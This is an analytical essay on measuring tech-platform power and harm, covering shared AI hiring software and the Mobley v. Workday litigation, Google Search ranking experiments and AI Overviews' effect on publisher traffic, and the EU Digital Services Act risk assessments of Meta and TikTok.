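Human recruiters may also share prejudices about names, accents or career gaps, so five of them could all reject the same person for the same bad reason. A shared model might then be an improvement, even though employers using it would all make the same mistakes.

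Whether a shared model is better for applicants than separate recruiters depends on how much the recruiters' mistakes overlap. If five recruiters each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all five reject 0.24% of those applicants. A shared model that wrongly rejects 5% makes one sixth as many mistakes for each employer, but all five employers then reject the same 5%, which is about twenty times as many people shut out everywhere. If the recruiters instead share a prejudice and all reject the same 10%, the model is better for both applicants and employers.

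The best available comparison is an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of the companies probably used algorithms, but not all from one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues report that the experiment found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But when they reanalysed the data, they found that applicants were rejected everywhere at almost exactly the rate expected if the companies had made their decisions independently.

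Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single provider. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent recruiters would rightly reject some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics data include this source of overlap, which the experiment largely removed. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of who would have done well in the jobs.

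Other evidence on people and algorithms is mixed. Some studies cited by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that employers who follow algorithmic recommendations find better or less conventional candidates. Another found that recruiters discriminated more with algorithmic recommendations than without them. In the study of commercial systems, Toups and colleagues also examined how models and human experts diagnose skin conditions. Both performed unequally across racial groups, but the models' joint failures showed racial disparities that the experts' did not.

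To settle the question for hiring, researchers would need to follow the same real applicants across employers that screen by hand and employers that share a software vendor, and to know which applicants could have done the job. Employers could provide some of that evidence by interviewing a random sample of the people their software rejects. If several employers in one trade adopted the same software at different times, researchers could check whether more of the qualified applicants were rejected by every employer as adoption spread.

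No single employer holds such records, but a vendor holds a large share of them. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to explore using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage the next company from doing so.

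### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a vendor to hand over evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to manage applications, including AI features that compare applicants with a job's requirements. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting.

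Mobley sued Workday, arguing that it acted as the employers' agent. If he had sued the employers, he would have needed a separate case against each one, with perhaps a single rejection as evidence. In July 2024 the court let his claims go ahead (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The surviving claims concern disparate impact, or discrimination in effect. The judge rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

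Judge Rita Lin then allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of 16 May 2025 also covers four other applicants, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. Workday's customers made their own decisions about different jobs, so the applicants needed something in common. Lin found it in an alleged "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She treated the vendor's system as the unit of analysis, whereas a New York audit table can describe only selection rates.

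Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune in July 2025 that its tools do not make hiring decisions and only compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants. It also disputes the plaintiffs' allegation that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases.

Two rulings in the summer of 2026 went mostly against Workday. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California law and rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in regulated hiring activities. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that let applicants bring the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.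 In September the applicants asked her to certify wider classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the people who joined. If that is right, many of them may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to Workday's AI.

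Less convincingly, Workday also takes the plaintiffs' statements as a sign that the features made no difference. The statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But rejection is the normal result of a job application. By the plaintiffs' figures, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Finding an effect would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants at the two kinds of employer.

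Even that comparison would be difficult for the age claim. Workday says the data it had to disclose contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. New York's audits can't provide the missing age analysis because they only have to cover race, ethnicity and sex.

The federal government is also less likely to help now. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but they have to find the money and evidence themselves.

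No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin will hear arguments on both of the company's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims separately. Each could show a history of rejections, but few could afford the experts needed to find out whether one vendor's software had caused them.

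## Google Search: measuring a platform's power by experiment

Google Search is easier to study than Workday's hiring software. Nobody outside Workday can rerun a job application with the software switched off, but researchers can rearrange search results on a volunteer's own computer and see whether the volunteer clicks on something else. They have used experiments like this to measure platform power, a company's ability to steer what users, suppliers or competitors do because they depend on its service. Economists and regulators have long struggled to quantify this power.

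### What a quality test leaves out

A search company can test a ranking by asking people to rate how well each result answers the query. Suppose two shops sell the same shoes at the same price and have equally useful websites. The raters will give the page of results the same score whichever shop comes first, but the shop in second place may get far fewer visitors. The score also doesn't show how many of a shop's customers arrive through the search engine, or whether they would find the shop some other way if it dropped out of the results.

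A better ranking may even increase dependence, since people who trust a search engine have less reason to look past the first result.

### Performative power

In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed measuring a platform's power by how much people's behaviour would change if the platform changed its algorithm. They call this performative power because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. For example, a search engine puts a page first because it predicts that people will click on it, and the top position makes them more likely to do so.

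To apply the definition, an investigator first chooses a set of participants, U, such as everyone who searches for running shoes, and a set of actions the platform could take, F, such as different ways to order the results. For each participant u, z(u) is what that person does now and z_f(u) is what the person would do if the platform took action f. The investigator also chooses a distance, dist, between the two behaviours. Performative power, P, is then:

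P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

In words, the investigator takes one possible action, works out how much it would change each participant's behaviour, and averages over all participants. P is the largest average that any of the actions would produce. (E stands for the expected value, because behaviour is partly random, and "sup" means the largest value when the list of actions is finite.)

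Suppose that a shoe shop is the first result, and that each searcher has a 40% chance of clicking on it. For simplicity, all searchers react in the same way. The distance is the change in that chance. (The figures are invented.)

| What the search engine does | Chance of a click on the shop | Distance from now |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page alone | 40% | 0 |
| Puts a row of advertisements on top | 30% | 0.10 |
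| Swaps the shop with the second result | 25% | 0.15 |
| Does both | 18% | 0.22 |

The search engine's performative power over clicks on the shop is 0.22. Testing only the swap would have shown that it was at least 0.15, so a single experiment can establish a minimum. But the number means little without the list of actions, because it would be 0.40 if the list included removing the shop from the results.

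Average click rates can also understate power. If a change led ten searchers to stop clicking on the shop and ten others to start, the shop's share would stay the same even though 20 people had changed their behaviour.

According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), an investigator can use the measure in advance to find out whether a platform could cause a particular change, or afterwards to measure the effect of something the platform did.

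### Why it needs no market definition

A company's market share depends on which services count as part of the market. Google competes with Bing, but a person looking for shoes might also search on Amazon. *Market or Markets?* (2024) calculated Google's share under several definitions of the market. Google and Bing handled 97% of its American participants' searches on general search engines. Counting Bing's searches also took some judgement, because Microsoft rewards people for using Bing.

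Even if everyone agreed on a company's market share, it would be a poor guide to the company's power. If 90% of people use one service but would leave as soon as it got worse, that service can't steer them very far. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, when just two companies offer perfect substitutes, neither has any performative power. Another standard measure, the Lerner index, compares a company's price with the cost of supplying one more unit. It helps little with search, where users pay nothing and nobody knows what a competitive market would look like.

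Performative power avoids these problems because it is measured from observed behaviour. A competitor that a regulator overlooks still affects the measurement, since participants who can go elsewhere are harder to steer.

Like the test of a single contractor, the measure can understate the combined effect of companies that behave alike. In another of Hardt and colleagues' models, several identical companies divide the participants equally. With ten companies, each has about a tenth of a monopoly's power, even if all ten demote the same shop. Hardt and colleagues point out that the power of companies that collude adds up. An investigator could also add up the power of companies that behave alike without an agreement, by treating a change at all ten as one action.

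### Rearranging the results for 85 volunteers

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea with a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed the results. This caused a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If a volunteer repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. It recorded the position of each click but not the query or the website.

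Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The team dropped each person's first four days, when they might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

Some arrangements swapped two of the first three ordinary results. Others hid the advertisements or the shopping box, a panel of product pictures and prices. The extension never added anything to a page, so the team measured a box's effect by comparing pages that showed it with pages where the extension had hidden it.

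| Change on Google | Share of clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | 44% |
| Swap it with the third result | 63% |
| Show a shopping box* | 23% |
| Show a shopping box and advertisements* | 44% |
| Show a shopping box and swap the top two results* | 53% |
| Show both and swap the top two results* | 66% |

*Only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box.

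In the simplest case, people clicked on Google's top result 43% of the time when it was shown first and 24% when it was shown second. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so any of these orders would tend to pass a quality test that treated clicks as a sign of relevance. Google's own order was probably still the best of them, since its top result drew more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there.

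The team chose these changes to imitate conduct that the European Commission had punished. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its results while showing its own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how an investigator could estimate a website's dependence. Suppose that 80% of a comparison site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page reduces clicks on the first result by 66% and on the second by somewhat less, the average reduction is about 53%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The 80% is realistic, because the Commission's decision reported shares of up to 82%. With only the smaller effect of the swap, the same calculation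 gives about 20%.

This calculation uses Google's share of one website's visitors, which the website's owner can look up without deciding what market Google is in.

### What the experiment cannot show

The team recruited its volunteers through personal contact or email, so the sample may not represent searchers in general. The results for Bing come from only about 600 searches. The 66% figure applies to searches with a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data, or roughly 1,500 clicks divided among several arrangements. The main finding is better supported, partly because the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places.

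The design also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how a person behaves in the next. The team kept the changes small to make this plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, which featured in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

A permanent change could have a different effect. Searchers might learn to scroll further or switch to a competitor, which would reduce Google's power. A demoted shop might buy advertisements to win back its place, or it might close, and searchers could then no longer choose it. An experiment that changes one search at a time cannot show which of these would happen.

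### AI summaries above the links

Google has since made a much bigger change to its results pages. In May 2024 it began showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries of information from other websites that usually appear above the links. Publishers fear that people who read a summary won't visit the websites it came from.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with another browser extension. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

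PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports figures from the paper's June 2026 revision. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.37 unpaid links to other websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose extension hid it. The summaries therefore reduced these clicks by about 40%. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Clicks on advertisements did not change detectably.

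Summaries appeared on about 41% of searches. Taking all searches together, websites lost roughly one unpaid click in six.

The rest of the group used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their searches. They clicked even less and were much less satisfied, but so many people dropped out or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

Wikipedia seems to have lost a smaller share of its visitors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, most of whose readers live in countries where Google did not yet show summaries by default. After Google launched the summaries in the United States, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or about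 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole decline, their visits fell by around 12% to 14%, which is closer to the experimental result. The study can't rule out that something else reduced English traffic at the same time.

### Google's reply

Google says that summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages through their links. It has criticised a widely quoted Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits.

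According to PPC Land, Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches skewed. The criticism is partly justified, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, and people may click less on those questions anyway. Pew's team adjusted for the wording of searches and said it could not establish cause. Another weakness is that the team checked which searches produced a summary in April, after people had made the searches. None of these problems affects the randomised experiment, which also found a large drop.

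Google also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left immediately. Satisfaction with search and the perceived ease of finding information didn't differ either. Summaries might still save people a few seconds that they don't remember in a survey, but the experiment gives little evidence that searchers gain much in return for the websites' losses.

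*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines whether the summaries use good sources and represent them accurately. This matters a great deal to someone looking up a medicine, but it is a different problem from whether people still visit the sources. A more accurate summary would do better on such a test and could give people even less reason to visit the source.

Searchers can now leave Google more easily, which should limit its power over them. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that Americans made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT. Websites don't necessarily benefit, since people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A session and a search aren't quite the same unit, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that publishers can lose visitors when their readers switch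 from Google to ChatGPT.

### The competition cases in late 2026

Competition law treats power differently depending on how a company got it and what it does with it. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The case largely concerned payments to Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) accepts that Google first won the market with a better product, but criticizes judges for refusing to break Google up after ruling against it in this case and in a separate one about advertising technology. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court.

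Both sides have appealed in the search case. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states want it to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies in a filing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

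The click experiments can't settle this appeal. A result moved down one place would lose the same share of clicks whether Google had won its users with better results or by paying Apple. To find out what the payments achieve, researchers would have to change people's default search engine and see how many changed it back.

The experiments are closer to the European case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and hotels, more favourably than competitors' services. This breaches the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest platforms. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that the fine also covers restrictions on developers in Google's app store. The Act bans the favourable ranking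 itself, so the Commission did not need to prove how many clicks competitors had lost. An experiment could still help it check whether Google's next design gives competitors a fairer chance.

Newer proceedings concern AI summaries. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, including whether publishers have a workable way to refuse this use and whether they are appropriately compensated for it. The American publisher Penske Media had sued Google in September. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of the summaries. Agarwal and Sen doubt this would bring back many visitors, because a summary written from other sources would still appear above the publisher's link. They also say their experiment does not establish a breach of competition law.

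### From power to harm

Hardt and colleagues regard performative power as a sign of potential harm and a reason to investigate further. The evidence an investigator needs next depends on who was allegedly harmed. If a competing shopping service claims that it lost customers because Google treated it unfairly, the investigator also needs to know whether Google demoted the service because it was worse.

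For a publisher, the missing step is showing that lost clicks led to lost income. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI summaries only in May 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so lost clicks would have to harm it in another way, such as by reducing the number of readers who become editors or donors.

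Some websites may benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found Reddit communities had more comments and more active users after exposure to AI summaries, which often cite Reddit.

The most serious claim is that people will publish less reliable information if fewer readers visit their websites, and that AI summaries will then get worse too. Two weeks of click data can't establish this. Researchers would have to follow what publishers produce over several years and compare subjects where summaries are common with subjects where they are rare. Some publishers might close before the researchers had a clear answer.

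A website owner might also object to depending on Google, even if Google never demotes the site. Young's definition of structural injustice supports this complaint to some extent, because it includes the threat of domination. But the owner would have to show that nothing effectively restrains Google's choices. European law now restrains some of them, although the Commission did not fine Google for its rankings under the Digital Markets Act until more than two years after the company had to comply.

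## Advertising built on tracking: the risk assessments of large platforms in Europe

Google can offer search for free because advertisers pay to appear beside the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Both companies record what people do and use the data to predict which advertisements will work on them. Critics call this the surveillance business model. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from advertising and recommendations. These assessments cover far more than a test of an AI model, but each company assesses itself.

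### How tracking earns money

Suppose Ana looks at running shoes in an online shop. The shop has put a piece of Meta's code on its website, and the code reports her visit to Meta. Meta links the visit to her Instagram account and adds it to its record of what she has liked, searched for and watched.

When Ana next opens Instagram, Meta's software runs an auction for each advertising space. The shop has stated what a sale is worth to it, say $5, and a model predicts how likely Ana is to buy. The software multiplies the two to get the expected value of showing her the advertisement, then adds a score for the advertisement's quality. The advertisement with the highest total wins. If the model has no data on Ana and puts her chance of buying at 0.1%, the space is worth half a cent to the shop. If it has a record of her visit and puts the chance at 0.2%, the space is worth a cent.

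Meta also earns more if Ana stays longer. Other models predict whether she will like, share, comment on or keep watching each available post, and the posts with the highest weighted total go to the top of her feed. In the table below she sees one advertisement a minute. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the quality score and the fact that winners often pay less than they bid.)

| Situation | Value of each advertisement | Minutes a day | Daily income from Ana |
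|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 0.5 cents | 30 | 15 cents |
| Tracking | 1 cent | 30 | 30 cents |
| Tracking, and a feed that keeps her ten minutes longer | 1 cent | 40 | 40 cents |

Longer visits also produce more data, which improves the predictions. Ana can end up staying up late even if nobody at the company wants her to. She can't change much on her own, because a model can still predict her interests from data about people who resemble her. If only one platform gave up tracking, it would lose advertisers to competitors that kept it, just as a contractor loses orders if it alone raises wages.

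### Objections to tracking, and what it pays for

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, wrote the best-known critique, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, Google discovered in the early 2000s that it held more data than it needed to improve its search engine, and that it could use this "behavioural surplus" to predict which advertisements people would click. This gave Google a reason to collect as much data as it could, and other companies followed. Zuboff also claims that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so competition pushes companies from watching people towards influencing them.

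In *Surveillance Giants*, published the same year, Amnesty International argued on human rights grounds that people could not freely consent to tracking by Google and Facebook because the companies had become too central to modern life for people to realistically refuse their terms. By this reasoning, the business model itself conflicts with the right to privacy, however carefully a company guards the data. Amnesty also saw a threat to freedom of thought and to equality, since companies can use profiles to influence or exclude people. Facebook rejected the comparison with state surveillance, replying that people choose to use its services on disclosed terms.

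In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers about how well they can persuade people. He attributes most of the companies' power to monopoly. The experiments on Google Search partly support him, because they shifted many clicks by reordering the results, without any psychological profile.

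Defenders of targeted advertising say it pays for services that billions of people use for free and helps small shops find the few people who might want their goods. Estimates of what tracking is worth to websites vary widely. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of targeting earned 52% less. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) studied one large American media company and found that its revenue was only about 4% higher when a visitor's tracking cookie was available. Neither result applies directly to Instagram, which can identify its users without cookies.

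There is better evidence that small advertisers benefit. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2022) targeted advertisements without using data from other websites and apps. The typical cost of winning a new customer rose by roughly a third, and small advertisers suffered more than large ones. The team had help from inside Meta, but the result is plausible. Buyers may do less well, since Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) found that products in targeted advertisements tended to cost more, and come from lower-quality sellers, than alternatives people could find by searching.

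None of this shows how much tracking a free service needs. To judge that, the useful comparison is Instagram under different rules. A world without Instagram is the wrong comparison for the same reason that having no job was the wrong one for data labellers. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Digital Services Act, the law already bans advertisements based on profiling to people whom a platform knows to be minors. The platforms still serve teenagers, though advertising based on adults' data may fund that service.

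### What a model's privacy test measures

Developers test whether a model gives away its training data. In one method, from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a tester hides an invented secret in the data, such as a random nine-digit number. After training, the tester ranks all the possible numbers by how likely the model considers them and calculates:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

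If the hidden number ranks first among the billion nine-digit numbers, its exposure is about 30, and someone could probably extract it. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. The concern is realistic, since in 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained people's names and contact details.

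Suppose an advertising company trains a model on a year of browsing records and the test finds no leaks. The company then starts recording what people watch on television and where they drive, and trains a new model. The new model leaks nothing either, so it gets the same score, although the company knows far more about the people it tracks. The test protects people from strangers who might extract their data, but not from the company itself, which has commercial reasons to keep the data private and use them.

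### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Digital Services Act, has a wider unit of analysis. Its Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must assess any systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service" or from its use, whereas the AI Act counts only risks specific to the capabilities of advanced models. Companies must do this every year, and also before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. There are four groups of risk:

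- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, which include privacy and data protection;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The Act also lists causes that companies must consider. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, they include recommender systems, content moderation, the systems that select and present advertisements, and the company's data practices. Companies should pay attention to the data collection behind recommendations and advertising, according to a passage in the Act's preamble that Reset Tech quotes in an evaluation of Instagram.

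Article 35 then requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Suppose a platform suspects its notifications keep teenagers awake. It could count how many sessions after midnight start with a notification, switch notifications off at night for a random half of teenagers, and compare how long the two groups stay online. If the difference is large, it could switch off night-time notifications for everyone under 18 and check again the next year. Large platforms routinely run experiments like this to improve their products.

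Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which sets the rules for these audits, defines the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted. Companies commonly choose their financial auditors too, but financial auditors have long-established standards for checking accounts, while no such standards exist for deciding whether a recommender system harms teenagers.

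Companies must publish the results, though they may remove confidential information from the public version. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* includes downloadable copies of its risk assessments, audits and responses to them. Meta publishes its description of how it profiles people in a separate document, under the Digital Markets Act.

Approved researchers can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and others can request public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as European Interest's *Commission* reported. Without such access, researchers have to rely largely on what the companies say about themselves.

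### What Meta reported in Europe and recorded internally

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's 2025 risk assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits in which states, school districts and families accuse the platforms of harming minors.

Meta's assessments of Facebook and Instagram cover eight areas of systemic risk and 22 "problem areas", which match the way the company organises its teams. This structure is convenient for Meta but makes it hard to see how a particular feature might cause a particular harm. Meta treats recommender systems as a factor that can influence all the risks, but most of the detail is about harmful posts and how Meta deals with them. Chapman and Steinberg list Meta's measures for recommendations and minors, and the only ones about advertising limit how advertisers may target minors. Meta hardly discusses ranking for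 engagement as a danger to minors' health.

Meta's figures are mostly counts of what it removed. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook took down 6.8 million posts under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and found 98.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the posts Facebook removed, so it would be the same if another 6.8 million had stayed up without anyone reporting them. More useful figures would be the share of teenagers who saw such posts and how many each of them saw.

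Meta had much more relevant data.

| Subject | Meta's 2025 assessments in Europe | Internal figures cited in the American lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications at night | No focus on whether they prolong use | 33% of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification |
| Parental supervision | Describes the tools but gives no rate of use | 0.38% of young American Instagram users had it in March 2025 |
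| Recommending accounts to follow | Admits it could connect "bad actors" to minors, and describes safeguards | Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months of 2023 |
| Controls over recommendations | Presents them as a safeguard | 0.029% of users tapped "Not Interested" between November 2023 and April 2024 |

An internal presentation estimated that 18.3% of American teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with "problematic use", such as repeatedly opening the app for a few seconds late at night. Before launching break reminders, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use them, and only 0.4% switched them on. Plaintiffs also cite a document under which ranking changes could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population.

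These documents come mainly from the plaintiffs, who chose the ones that help their case. They mostly concern Americans, and some predate Meta's current safeguards. A third of night-time sessions began with a notification, but notifications didn't necessarily cause all of them, since some teenagers would have opened the app anyway. The documents still show that Meta could measure these things, because it had done so.

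The TikTok documents show how much defaults matter. TikTok turned on a daily screen-time reminder for everyone, and between 77% and 91% of users had it in 2024. Only about 1.5% used its screen-time breaks, which they had to turn on themselves. Users also didn't necessarily benefit from the tools they had. In one internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of TikTok's videos suggesting a break. TikTok's managers had at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, which would have ruled out more effective tools.

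### What outside analysts found

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate. It found no substantive progress between the first published assessments and those of November 2025. Companies still mostly described the risks as the work of "bad actors", such as people who spread false claims on purpose. This resembles Young's liability model. If a company looks only for people who break its rules, it will not examine a feed that promotes anger because angry people comment more.

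Chapman and Steinberg found the same emphasis on content and found no measurements of whether the safeguards worked. Bernard (2025) points out in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that the reports are still rare examples of technology companies publicly discussing the harm they might do to society. Few AI developers publish anything comparable about labour or market power.

National regulators could demand better reports. They sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the measures against them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) issued its second overview in July.

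### The Commission's cases

The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It first publishes preliminary findings, which the company can contest. Its main recent cases against X, TikTok and Meta had reached the following stages by early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading "verified" badges, its archive of advertisements, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine |
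| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| April 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protections on minors' accounts | Preliminary |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in its recommendations | Preliminary |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary |

The fine against X concerned breaches of transparency rules, not its risk assessments. X later proposed changes, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is also challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

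The February finding against TikTok was the first on addictive design. The Commission believes that an endless supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The case against Meta matches the gap Chapman and Steinberg described five months earlier. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors used its services at night and did not consider features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The Commission saw internal documents as well as the assessments, so its finding doesn't rest on what Meta chose to publish. The Commission wants Meta to switch off features such as autoplay and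 infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make recommendations less dependent on engagement.

Evidence that platforms harm health is weaker than evidence on how people use them. Heavy and compulsive use is associated with poor sleep and depression, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. A committee of the American National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. It could still seriously harm a minority. Platforms could help settle the question by changing a feature for a random group of users and tracking what happens.

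The "rabbit hole" case is the closest the Commission has come to testing a structural cause. Its investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips of what people eat in a day. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and did not need access to the exact algorithm. A moderator who judged each clip separately would have passed them all, but the Commission is concerned that hundreds of similar clips in a row can harm someone already struggling with food or sadness.

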